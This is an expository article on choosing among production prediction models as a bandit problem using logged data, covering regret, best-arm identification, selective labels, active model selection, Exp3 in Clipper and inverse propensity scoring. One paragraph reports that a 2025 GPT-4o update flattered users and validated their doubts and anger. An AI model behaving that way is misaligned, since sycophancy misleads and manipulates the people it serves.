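# Choosing among competing prediction models in production as a multi-armed bandit problem with offline logged data

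## Many candidate models, one live system

A company that runs a recommender system or a fraud filter usually has more trained prediction models than it can use. Its engineers retrain the current model on fresh data or try another architecture, and each attempt produces a candidate model, meaning one that could go into production. But the live system answers each request with a single model and records an outcome for that model alone. If a music service shows a listener a jazz album and the listener scrolls past, nobody learns whether the listener would have clicked on the podcast that another model ranked first. Choosing a model under this restriction is an instance of the multi-armed bandit problem, the standard mathematical treatment of repeated choice among options of unknown value. Unlike in the textbook version, a team with a system in production already has logs of past requests, the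 decisions the system made and the outcomes that followed.

The model now serving live traffic is the incumbent, and a candidate that might replace it is a challenger. In *Model Selection for Production System via Automated Online Experiments*, Dai, Chandar and colleagues (2021) explain that choosing the model that is most accurate on data held back from training works badly in industry, because the model is one component among many and the business metric depends on how users respond to the whole system.

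Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, compared a common accuracy measure, recall at 20, with live results at the German online retailer OTTO. Recall at 20 is the share of clicks in the test data for which the clicked item was among the model's first 20 suggestions. A 1% increase in recall was associated with a 0.9% higher click rate but 0.2% fewer purchases per click. The shop sold more overall, but a manager who watched only purchases per click would have rejected the more accurate model. Measurement noise can also make an offline score look less predictive than it is. In an example from Spotify in *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), the score explains 60% of the variation in live effects, but a naive calculation gives 24% because noise in both measurements weakens the correlation.

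### The problem stated formally

Dai and colleagues start from a set $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate models and a limited budget of live experiments. The goal is to identify

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M_i \in \mathcal{M}} v(M_i),$$

where $v(M_i)$ is the utility of the whole system when model $M_i$ serves it. They confine themselves to metrics that average an immediate reaction, such as a click rate. A request arrives with an input $x$ (the user, the time of day), the model returns a decision $a$ (the item to show), and the user's reaction yields a number $m$, the reward: 1 for a click, say, and 0 for none. Then

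$$v(M_i) = \int\!\!\int\!\!\int m \; p(m \mid a, x)\; p(a \mid x, M_i)\; p(x)\; dm\, da\, dx.$$

In words: take requests as they come, let the model decide, let users react, and average the reactions. (The published formula leaves the integral over $m$ implicit.)

The team already knows $p(a \mid x, M_i)$, since it can run any candidate on any stored request and see its decision. It does not know $p(x)$, the mix of requests, but the logs hold a large sample of it. The hardest factor to estimate is $p(m \mid a, x)$, which describes how users react to a decision. This factor is the same whichever model made the decision, so old data is useful for judging new models. If a user clicked an item the incumbent showed, that click is also evidence about any challenger that would have shown the same item for that request. Dai and colleagues use the logged data to fit a surrogate model, a statistical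 model that predicts the reward of decisions not yet tried, and use its predictions to choose the next experiment.

All of this assumes that $m$ is the right number to average. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in a small live test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it within days. A better selection algorithm would have chosen the wrong model too, because the recorded rewards favoured it.

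Sometimes the outcome that matters arrives too late for the learning algorithm to use, so it has to rely on a faster signal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with push notifications at Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, where conversions take weeks to appear. The paper also constructs an artificial case in which such a signal fails. The fast signal correlated strongly with the true outcome across users (+0.77), but ranking the competing messages by it exactly reversed their true order. A system that maximised the signal did 50% worse than one that chose messages at random.

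### Arms, rewards and regret

*Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces bandit models to work from the 1930s on medical trials. A doctor has several treatments for the same symptom, does not know how well each works, and must treat patients one after another while finding out. The name comes from casinos, where a slot machine is called a "one-armed bandit" and a player facing a row of them must decide which arm to pull. There are $K$ arms, and arm $a$ gives random rewards with an unknown mean $\mu_a$. In each round $t$, the player picks one arm and receives a reward $X_t$. For a team with several models, each candidate is an arm, and the reward is the number recorded after the model has served a request.

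The player sees only the reward of the chosen arm. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls this bandit feedback, as opposed to full feedback, where the results of all the options are visible. For example, an investor who bought one stock can still look up how the others did. Under bandit feedback, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, nobody can directly assess an option without playing it. A team must therefore balance exploration, which means serving requests with models of uncertain worth to learn how well those models perform, against exploitation, which means serving requests with the model that looks best so far. Sending a request to a doubtful challenger may lose a click, but a team that never does so may keep an inferior incumbent for good.

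Regret puts a number on the cost of learning. Write $\mu^*$ for the mean reward of the best arm and call $\mu^* - \mu_a$ the gap of arm $a$. After $T$ requests the regret is

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_t\Big] = \sum_a (\mu^* - \mu_a)\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

where $N_a(T)$ counts the requests that model $a$ served. The right-hand side is the easier one to think with: multiply each model's gap by the number of requests it is expected to serve, and add up. An algorithm with low regret moves traffic away from poor models quickly, though it can never drop them at once, since it has to find out which ones they are.

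### Earning while learning, or picking a winner

A team that wants to settle on one model has a different aim. Kaufmann and Garivier give the case of a company with several versions of its website, which may prefer to experiment for a while, lose some profit in the process, and then show the winner to a much larger audience. This is best-arm identification: finding the arm with the highest mean, without counting the rewards lost on the way. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, break any such procedure into a rule for which arm to try next, a rule for when to stop, and a rule for which arm to recommend at the end. They then distinguish two settings:

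- **Fixed confidence.** The team sets an error probability $\delta$, say 5%. The procedure must recommend the best arm with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever the true means are, and among procedures that do so the best one needs the fewest trials on average.
- **Fixed budget.** The team sets the number of trials in advance, and the procedure should make the probability of a wrong recommendation as small as it can.

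Fixed confidence suits a team that can wait, since nobody knows beforehand how long the test will run. A team with a launch date may prefer a fixed budget, which sets when the test ends but gives no advance guarantee about the error. Agrawal, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification in Bandits with Access to Offline Data* that if two arms tie for best, a fixed-confidence procedure will probably never stop, because there is no difference to detect.

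When two models perform almost equally well, choosing the wrong one hardly matters in practice. Simple regret reflects this because it is the difference in performance between the best model and the one finally recommended. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) use it in *Active Offline Policy Selection* to measure success on this kind of problem, with many candidates, plentiful logs and few live trials.

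It would be convenient if one algorithm served both aims. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that they conflict. Suppose that an algorithm, whatever arms it faces, keeps its expected regret after $n$ rounds below some constant times $\varepsilon(n)$. Then for any three or more arms with yes-or-no rewards and distinct means below 1, there is an ordering of the arms for which the expected simple regret is at least

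$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\varepsilon(n)},$$

with $\Delta$ the smallest gap and $D$ a constant. The best attainable regret grows like $\ln n$. Put that into the bound and simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of $n$, whereas trying all arms equally often makes it shrink exponentially. The cause is easy to see. A low-regret algorithm soon starves the models that look worse, and if one of them was merely unlucky at the start, the algorithm gathers too little evidence to notice. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that simple regret calls for different algorithms.

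The theorem applies as $n$ grows large, and it does not cover comparing one incumbent with one challenger. Bubeck and colleagues found that for small and moderate $n$, algorithms built for low regret can also give the better recommendation. So the choice between minimizing regret and making the best final recommendation should depend mainly on whether poor choices do harm during testing or only afterwards. They illustrate this with a severe disease and a cosmetic cream. In the disease trial, later successes cannot make up for giving a patient the wrong treatment, so the aim is to minimize regret. The cream's maker tests several formulas before selling one, so only the quality of the formula it sells matters.

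Most teams replacing a recommender are in a similar position to the maker of the cream, since the test lasts a few weeks and the winner may be used for a year. Low regret becomes the better aim when a single bad decision does serious harm, as a bad loan does, or when the winner will soon be replaced. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from the hosting company Vercel that give AI models in use a half-life of about six weeks. These figures come from one vendor and cover models released by outside laboratories, not models that a shop retrains itself. But if a model is replaced that soon, a two-week test takes up a substantial part of the winner's time in use, and the rewards lost during the test are no longer negligible.

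### What logs and live experiments cost

The company already has its logs, and analysing them puts no user at risk. But past models decided what the logs contain. Where a challenger would have shown something else, the logs hold no outcome for its choice unless the old system sometimes departed at random from its own first choice. To use these departures, an analyst needs the propensity, which is the probability with which the logging system took the decision it recorded. Off-policy evaluation estimates from logs how a model that did not produce them would have performed. It gives correspondingly more weight to rare decisions, such as one with propensity 0.01, which the system would take once in a hundred identical requests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a production system that stores the probability of each action for this kind of correction. At Thumbtack,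 the logs came from a test that chose among messages almost uniformly at random, so the propensities were known by design. Random choice makes evaluation easier, but it usually shows users an item that the incumbent model rated lower than its first choice.

An A/B test is a live experiment in which the system assigns each user at random to one of two versions and compares the average reward of the two groups. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the versions. The result includes a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true difference given the data. The method used to compute a 95% interval gives a range that contains the true difference in about 95 experiments out of 100.

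A/B tests often take days or weeks, while offline evaluations take hours, according to Schultzberg. The OTTO experiment ran for two weeks and split about 26.5 million impressions among five groups. A poor challenger harms users and loses revenue for as long as the test lasts. The survey of reinforcement learning in economics reports that Meta trains its bidding policy conservatively on logged data because mistakes in live auctions are costly. The number of users also limits how many models can run side by side.

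Comparing candidate models uses resources even before users see any of them. Luo (2026) observes in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* that training a full-scale model for every proposed change takes a prohibitive amount of computing, while a single small-scale experiment often gives misleading results. Wilm and Normann avoided training five models by building one with an adjustable setting and giving each group of users a different value.

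Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, describe the customary approach, which is to screen candidates using logs and make the final decision with an A/B test. They judge a method by its selection error rate, the probability that it picks the worse of two models, and found in their own simulation that a plain A/B comparison can err more often than an estimate from logs. Starting the live experiment from scratch after screening also discards what the logs showed about the remaining candidates. A warm start instead begins the experiment with the estimates from the logs, as Konyushkova and colleagues do. Agrawal and colleagues note that the team may need few live trials or none if the logs are plentiful and still reflect current conditions; if the logs are stale or unrepresentative, the team can still find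 the best arm, but with more live trials.

### Recommender A and challenger B

Suppose a recommender, A, shows one item per request and gets a click on 5.0% of requests. Its owners have trained a challenger, B, which would get a click on 5.5% of the same requests, though nobody knows this yet. In bandit terms, A and B are the arms, a click is a reward of 1, and the gap between the arms is half a percentage point.

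Model A has 1,000,000 logged requests. In 100,000 of them, the system chose the item at random, showing A's choice with probability 0.9 and each of ten other items with probability 0.01. In the other 900,000, it always showed A's choice. Model B picks from the same eleven items and disagrees with A on 30% of requests. The engineers can measure this disagreement without live users by running B on the stored requests. But only the randomised requests give direct evidence of how users would have responded to B's choices where they differ from A's.

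B would earn 10% more clicks than A, which is a generous advantage. By contrast, the new recommender in *Click A, Buy B* (2025) raised its company's main business metric by 0.25% in a two-week live test, a statistically significant gain.

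## When choosing a model is a bandit problem and when it is not

Whether a team needs a bandit algorithm depends on whether it can score every model on a request, no matter which one serves it. Suppose a weather service has two models that forecast tomorrow's temperature. It publishes only one forecast, but it can score both against the next day's thermometer reading. Engineers call this shadow mode: a challenger receives copies of live requests and records its answers without showing them to users, while the incumbent keeps serving. When the outcomes arrive, the engineers score all the models on the same cases. This is full feedback, and it makes exploration unnecessary. The service can always publish the forecast of the model that looks best so far, because publishing another model's forecast would provide no extra information.

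Scoring models on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. An unusual day makes both forecasts worse, so the difference between the two errors usually varies less than either error does. In an A/B test, each model serves different users, so some of the measured difference is due to chance in how users were assigned.

The recommenders A and B fail the test. In shadow mode, engineers can record B's choices and response time, but not clicks on items that nobody saw. When the models agree, a click counts for both, so feedback is partial only on requests where they disagree. The share of these requests limits how much the models' click rates can differ. If two models disagree on 1% of requests, their click rates differ by at most one percentage point.

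Some problems resemble weather forecasting but differ in that acting on the prediction hides part of the outcome. A shop that forecasts demand for bread usually learns the next day how many loaves it sold. But if the model forecast 80 and the shop ordered 80 from the bakery and sold them all, the shop can't tell whether customers wanted 85 or 120, so it can't grade a rival model that forecast 100.

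### Selective labels

Lending is the standard example of a prediction whose errors can go unobserved, because a bank doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Suppose a bank's incumbent model approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of them (5%) defaulted. A challenger would also approve 600, including 500 of the same people, 20 of whom defaulted. It would have refused the other 100 borrowers, avoiding their 10 defaults. But it would instead lend to 100 people the bank turned away, and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. The challenger's default rate could be anywhere from 3.3% (20 in 600), if all of them had repaid, to 20% (120 in 600), if none had. It would be lower than the incumbent's only if fewer than 10 of these 100 people would have defaulted.

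Of the 500 applicants with known outcomes, 20 defaulted, or 4%. Applying that rate to the rejected applicants assumes that they resemble the accepted ones, but the incumbent rejected them because it rated them as riskier. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls using only the accepted cases a naive solution. In its setting, a model computes a score $f_\theta(X)$ for each applicant, and the lender observes the outcome $Y$ only if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Replacing the model therefore also changes which outcomes the lender will observe next year.

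The name for this difficulty comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which describes it for bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) writes the usual benchmark error as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\mu(X))^2 \mid Z=1\big],$$

where $\mu(X)$ is the model's prediction and $Z=1$ marks the cases whose outcomes past decisions allowed anyone to observe. A model can have a small error on that group and a large one on everybody else. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out the awkward consequence that the evaluation data come from the very decision system that the team wants to improve.

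*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates selective labels to bandits, since in both cases only the chosen action produces an outcome. Lending differs from recommendation because, if the reward is profit, a refused application earns exactly zero. The challenger's reward is therefore known whenever it would refuse someone the incumbent accepted, but the logs contain no outcomes for people whom only the challenger would accept. Fraud filters work the same way, since the operator eventually learns whether a payment that went through was fraudulent but may never learn this about a blocked one.

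The bank could fill in the missing labels by guessing them, which credit analysts call reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) developed a version that infers labels for selected rejected applicants and adds them to the training data. They found that this had only modest potential to improve models, and they judged correcting the evaluation for the missing applicants to be much more promising.

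### Labels that exist but cost money

Some cases fall between the thermometer and the loan. A hospital with ten models that classify scans can ask a radiologist for the correct label of any scan, and that one label scores all ten models. Feedback is full but expensive, so the hospital has to choose which scans to send to the radiologist. It can compare the models without giving any patient a doubtful model's answer. Research on this problem is called active model selection.

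Most of its methods look for cases on which the candidates disagree. In *All models are wrong, some are useful*, Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024) start by giving each candidate the same probability of being the best. After each label, they multiply a candidate's probability by $1-\varepsilon$ if it was right and by $\varepsilon$ if it was wrong, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. They next label the case expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a single case that one candidate gets right and another gets wrong moves the odds between them from 1:1 to 9:1. This shift proved too large, and higher values of $\varepsilon$ worked better. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the odds move only to 1.5:1. In tests on more than 1,500 classifiers, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest competing method to find the best classifier.

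*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method for choosing a model with fewer labels. CODA keeps an estimate of how often each model gives each answer for each true class, and it starts these estimates from the majority opinion of all the candidates. On 26 benchmark tasks, it came within one percentage point of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and it beat all earlier methods on 18 tasks. It failed badly on two tasks where one class is far larger than the other. Its cumulative regret over the first 100 labels was 6.1 times that of labelling cases at random on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, and 2.3 times on CivilComments, a test of spotting toxic comments. On CoLA, CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were and chose a model that only ever predicted one of them. This failure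 is a serious concern for fraud screening, where honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones.

Language models add the complication that answers are free text, so there is no fixed list of possible labels. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, replace the list with the candidates' own answers. Their rule picks the query $q$ that minimizes

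$$\sum_j \sum_k P(j)\,P(k)\; s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big),$$

where $P(j)$ is the current probability that model $j$ is best and $s$ measures how similar two answers are. In words, it asks for the correct answer to the question on which the likely winners differ most. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, it found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. That range is more informative than the "up to" figures common in this literature, which describe the most favourable dataset. The method assumes a reliable annotator and a fixed set of models.

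The number of labels also depends on what the team wants to measure. If the criterion is accuracy, a case on which every candidate gives the same answer cannot change their ranking. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, shows that such cases can change the ranking when confidence matters, as in a system that handles high-confidence cases and passes the rest to a person. Two models may give identical answers but rank them differently by confidence, and the worse model is the one that ranks its mistakes higher. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labelling the cases of disagreement settled every choice by accuracy but none by a confidence-based score. For that score, even the smallest sufficient set of labels, picked with hindsight, averaged more than half of the dataset. These figures are compatible with CODA's 25 labels because Kuboyama requires certainty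 about which model would win on the fully labelled dataset, whereas CODA's figure is for finding a near-best model by accuracy.

In production, cases arrive one at a time, and the team must decide immediately whether to request a label for each. In *Which LLM to pick?*, Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026) have every candidate model answer each prompt, then request the correct answer with a probability $q_t$ that rises with the disagreement among the models and the uncertainty about which is best. If they request it, they divide every model's loss by $q_t$, so that labeled prompts count for more when they had a low chance of being labeled. Their method needed up to 72% fewer labels than competing methods, but it takes extra computation because every candidate must answer every prompt.

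### Choosing the reward

The choice of reward often determines whether a team has a bandit problem. Suppose a translation service has several models. If the reward is agreement with a professional translation, one such translation can be used to score every model. If the reward is whether the customer renews a subscription, only the translations the customer received can affect it, so feedback is partial. Accuracy is usually easier to measure but can diverge from the business metric, as in the OTTO experiment. A team can therefore screen candidates for accuracy in shadow mode and use live traffic only to compare the remaining models on the business metric.

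Some rewards can be computed without observing an outcome. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior*, choose among models that recommend bail amounts, with fairness as the reward. They generate artificial defendants covering every combination of gender and race, send them to a model, and count low variance in the recommended bail as a success. They choose which model to assess next using Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm that keeps a probability distribution for each arm's success rate, draws one random value from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. Because the score depends only on the models' outputs, the court could compute it for all of them at any time, so the bandit algorithm saves computation but does not make up for missing feedback.

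Costs can be subtracted from the reward or used to exclude models that exceed a limit. Subtracting them requires that costs and rewards share a unit. Suppose a click is worth 40 cents and B's click rate is half a percentage point higher than A's. B's advantage is then worth 0.2 cents per request, and if B's extra computing costs more than that, A is the better arm.

How to account for a model's slowness depends on the reward. If the reward is a live click, it already reflects the users who left before the page loaded, so a further penalty for slowness would count the same harm twice. Accuracy does not reflect slowness, and if it is the reward, a strict time limit is simpler than a penalty. Clipper (Crankshaw, Wang and colleagues, 2016), a prediction server built at the University of California, Berkeley, lets an application set such a limit, for example 20 milliseconds. When Clipper combines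 predictions from several models, it uses only those that have arrived by the deadline, on the principle that a late prediction is worse than an inaccurate one.

### Choosing what counts as one pull

One pull of an arm can be a single request, a stretch of time or a whole deployment. Treating each request as a pull lets the algorithm change models most often. This suits rewards that can be attributed to one request, such as a click, provided that serving one request does not affect the next. If a user gets recommendations from model A in the morning and model B in the afternoon, the afternoon's clicks may partly reflect the morning's recommendations. Assigning each user to a single model avoids this but leaves fewer independent units.

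Longer pulls are necessary when the reward can only be measured over a group of requests, such as the share of frauds that a filter catches. They also make each reward less noisy by averaging over more requests. With a click rate of 5%, the reward from one request has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, while the mean of 10,000 independent requests has one of about 0.22. But requests in the same period are not fully independent, because they share the hour, the weather and the day's news, and that shared variation does not average out however many requests the period holds. The advertising company Xaxis used 15-minute slots. Dai and colleagues use much longer pulls, treating an entire live experiment with one model as a single trial, so a year may allow only a few dozen. With so few, a team can hardly try every candidate even once and has to rely on a surrogate model for the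 rest.

Retraining causes a different difficulty, because it changes the arm. If a model's average reward was 5.0% in its first version and 5.4% in its second, the combined average of 5.2% describes neither. The cleanest solution is to freeze all versions until the test ends, which is practical for a two-week test but rarely for a six-month one. A team can also treat each new version as a new arm, but this discards what the team learned about the old version and adds an arm with every retraining. Or it can define the arm as the training procedure, such as "this architecture, retrained every night". The reward then averages over versions, which is the right quantity if the company intends to keep retraining the winner. Anisetti and colleagues take an intermediate approach for models whose behaviour changes, carrying over part of the evidence from one evaluation window to the next.

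The standard bandit theorems do not allow for models that retrain on data collected during the test. The requests that A serves become training examples for B, so pulling one arm changes another.

### Clipper and the Exp3 algorithm

Clipper is an early example of a serving system with a bandit algorithm built in. Its simplest selection policy uses Exp3, an algorithm that makes few assumptions about how rewards arise. Every deployed model $i$ starts with a weight $s_i = 1$. For each request, Clipper picks model $i$ at random with probability

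$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

It then observes a loss $L$ between 0 and 1, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong, and updates the weight of the model it used:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta L}{p_i}\right).$$

The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly Clipper reacts to recent feedback. All the other weights stay as they are.

Suppose Clipper chooses among three speech recognisers with $\eta = 0.3$. In the first round, each has probability 1/3. Clipper draws model 2, which gets every word wrong, so the loss is 1 and the model's weight becomes $\exp(-0.3 \times 1 / 0.333) = 0.407$. In the second round, Clipper draws model 1, which now has probability 0.416. It gets one word in five wrong, so the loss is 0.2 and its weight becomes $\exp(-0.3 \times 0.2 / 0.416) = 0.866$.

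| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probabilities in round 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Weights after round 1 | 1 | 0.407 | 1 |
| Probabilities in round 2 | 41.6% | 16.9% | 41.6% |
| Weights after round 2 | 0.866 | 0.407 | 1 |
| Probabilities in round 3 | 38.1% | 17.9% | 44.0% |

Model 3 now has the highest probability of being selected, although it has not served any requests. Exp3 only lowers weights, so an untried model's probability rises whenever another model errs, and Exp3 eventually selects it.

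The division by $p_i$ is an importance weight. Without it, a model that serves often would collect more penalties than an equally good model that serves rarely. Dividing by $p_i$ makes the expected penalty in any round $p_i \times \eta L / p_i = \eta L$, which does not depend on $p_i$. The estimate is right on average but noisy, because the penalty for a mistake by a model with probability 0.01 is multiplied by 100. Turrin and colleagues use the same correction, but they divide by the probability of buying a label, and one purchase updates the weights of all the models.

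Crankshaw and colleagues tested Exp3 by running 20,000 image-recognition queries through five models, with feedback after each query. They degraded the best model after 5,000 queries and let it recover after 10,000. Exp3 moved traffic away from the degraded model, then gradually sent it back. Its overall error rate was lower than that of any single model used throughout.

In this experiment, the labels would have allowed Clipper to score all five models at once. The images came from CIFAR-10, a public dataset that gives the correct label for every picture, and a correct label can be used to score any model that has classified the picture. In actual use, it depends on the kind of feedback. A user who tags a photograph supplies the true answer, which can be used to score all the models. If a user only signals that the answer was wrong, Clipper can score only the model that gave it and any others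 that would have given the same answer. Crankshaw and colleagues mention both kinds of feedback.

They chose Exp3 mainly to save computation, because it runs only one model per request. Clipper's alternative policy, Exp4, runs every model, combines the predictions in a weighted average and updates each weight from that model's own error. Running only one model slows learning. With $K$ models and $T$ requests, the standard regret guarantee is of order $\sqrt{T \ln K}$ for exponential weights under full feedback and $\sqrt{TK \ln K}$ for Exp3. The second bound is about 2.2 times the first for five models and ten times for a hundred. A team that receives labels whichever model it serves should compare this extra regret with the cost of running its candidates in shadow mode, perhaps on only a sample of requests.

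### Bandits against other deployment rules

McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment*, tested bandit algorithms against the rules that engineering teams commonly use. They used two public datasets, one for predicting from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and one for detecting bank fraud, where 1.1% of cases are fraudulent. They split each dataset into eight consecutive chunks and, at the end of each chunk, trained a new model on all the data so far. Within a chunk, the data arrived in batches, and a deployment rule chose which of the existing models to use. They measured performance on the last six chunks.

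Three of the rules were conventional: always deploy the newest model, deploy it only if its validation score beats the current model's, or deploy it if it wins an A/B test. The other three were bandit algorithms: epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bound (UCB) and Thompson sampling. Epsilon-greedy uses the arm with the best record most of the time and a random arm with probability $\epsilon$. UCB adds a bonus to rarely tried arms and picks the arm with the highest total. The census scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The fraud scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks frauds above honest cases. Higher is better in both columns.

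| Deployment rule | Census | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 0.6571 | 0.0545 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.6417 | 0.0690 |
| UCB | 0.6398 | 0.0529 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.6117 | 0.0548 |
| Validation score | 0.5995 | 0.0649 |
| Always the newest | 0.5915 | 0.0523 |

McClendon and colleagues conclude that bandit methods match or exceed traditional ones. Their census results do not support this, because the A/B test performed best. On the fraud data, epsilon-greedy won overall, but it and the validation rule each led in three of the six chunks. The models for that dataset were also deliberately overfitted, so the early ones were the best and a rule did well by not upgrading. The A/B rule compared only the newest model with the current one and could not return to an older model. Epsilon-greedy also used a different exploration rate on each dataset, 0.1 and 0.3, and a team in production would have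 to choose its rate before seeing the results.

The reward is odd as well. A model received 1 if its score on a batch was higher than on the previous batch, and 0 otherwise. Under that definition, a good model and a bad one whose scores merely fluctuate both earn about one half, because the reward measures improvement and ignores the level. (A second formula in the paper compares the current model with whichever model served the previous batch. That at least favours a switch from a worse model to a better one.)

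Both datasets contain the true label for every case, and the study's A/B rule scored its two models on the same samples, so the study had full feedback. An obvious seventh rule would have been to score every stored model on each batch as its labels arrived and use the one with the best recent record. McClendon and colleagues did not include this rule, so their results cannot show that exploration helped. In a real bank, the fraud filter would block some payments and hide their outcomes, and a bandit algorithm might then be useful. But the bank could not have run the study's A/B test either, because each payment would have revealed at most the outcome of the decision actually taken.

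## What logs alone can show

Even with partial feedback, a team can learn something about a challenger from past requests on which the old system took the decision the challenger would take. To use these records, an analyst treats each model as a rule that gives a probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ to each possible decision $a$ on request $x$. Most production models always give the same answer to the same request, so $\pi$ is 1 for the model's choice and 0 for every other decision. The logging system has its own rule, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, and a record's propensity is the value of $\pi_0$ for the logged decision.

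### Inverse propensity scoring

Averaging the rewards of all records in which the logged decision matches the challenger's over-represents the decisions that the logging system preferred. In the 100,000 randomised requests of the recommender example, a request produces a match with probability 0.9 if B agrees with A and with probability 0.01 if it doesn't. Few of the requests on which the models disagree would therefore enter the average, although only those requests can produce a difference in the models' expected rewards.

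Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) restores the balance by dividing each matching reward by its propensity, much as Exp3 divides each loss by the probability of the model it used. With $n$ records, each holding a request $x_i$, a decision $a_i$ and a reward $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat v_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}.$$

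A matching record with propensity 0.01 gets weight 100, and a record that doesn't match gets weight 0.

The proof that this works takes one line. Let $q(x,a)$ be the mean reward of decision $a$ on request $x$. The logging system takes decision $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the expected contribution of a request is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

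The propensity cancels, leaving the mean reward the challenger would have earned on that request. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated logs.

The cancellation requires correct propensities and overlap, meaning that $\pi_0$ must be positive wherever $\pi$ is. In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) also make the standard assumption of no hidden confounding, that nothing missing from the record influenced both the decision and the reward. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) allows the propensities to change in response to earlier outcomes, as long as each probability is fixed before the decision, so a team can reuse the logs of an earlier bandit experiment.

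### What 100,000 randomised requests are worth

A and B choose the same item on about 70,000 of the randomised requests. The system showed that item on 63,000 of them, and each of those records has weight 1.11. On the other 30,000 requests, the system showed B's item only about 300 times, and each of those records has weight 100.

Suppose that B's click rate is 5.5% whether or not the models agree. A's is then 5.5% where they agree and 3.8% where they don't. The 300 records contain about 16 clicks, and each click adds a tenth of a percentage point to B's estimated click rate. The gap between the models is half a point, so five more clicks would double it and five fewer would eliminate it. A count of about 16 typically varies by about four by chance alone.

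The variance of one weighted record is

$$0.055\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9} + \frac{0.3}{0.01}\right) - 0.055^2 \approx 1.69.$$

A live request served by B has a variance of $0.055 \times 0.945 \approx 0.052$, about 1/32 of the variance for a randomised request. The 100,000 randomised requests therefore estimate B's click rate about as precisely as 3,100 live ones would. The standard error is 0.41 percentage points, and a typical 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 6.3%. This includes A's 5.0%, so the engineers can't tell which model is better.

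The other 900,000 requests, which always showed A's choice, hardly help because nearly all of the uncertainty is about the 30% of requests where the models disagree.

The records would have been more useful if the system had chosen uniformly among the eleven items. Every match would then have weight 11, and the same 100,000 requests would be worth about 8,600 live ones. But ten users in eleven would have seen an item that A did not choose. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe this as a trade-off between reward and coverage. Concentrating on decisions with high rewards reduces variance, but it can leave too few records of the decisions that a new model would make.

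### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

Part of the noise in IPS comes from how often the logging system happened to take the challenger's decision. Suppose it showed B's item 330 times instead of 300 on the requests where the models disagree. The weights then add up to 103,000 instead of 100,000, and the estimate rises from 5.5% to about 5.7% even if users click at exactly the same rate. The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

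$$\hat v_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

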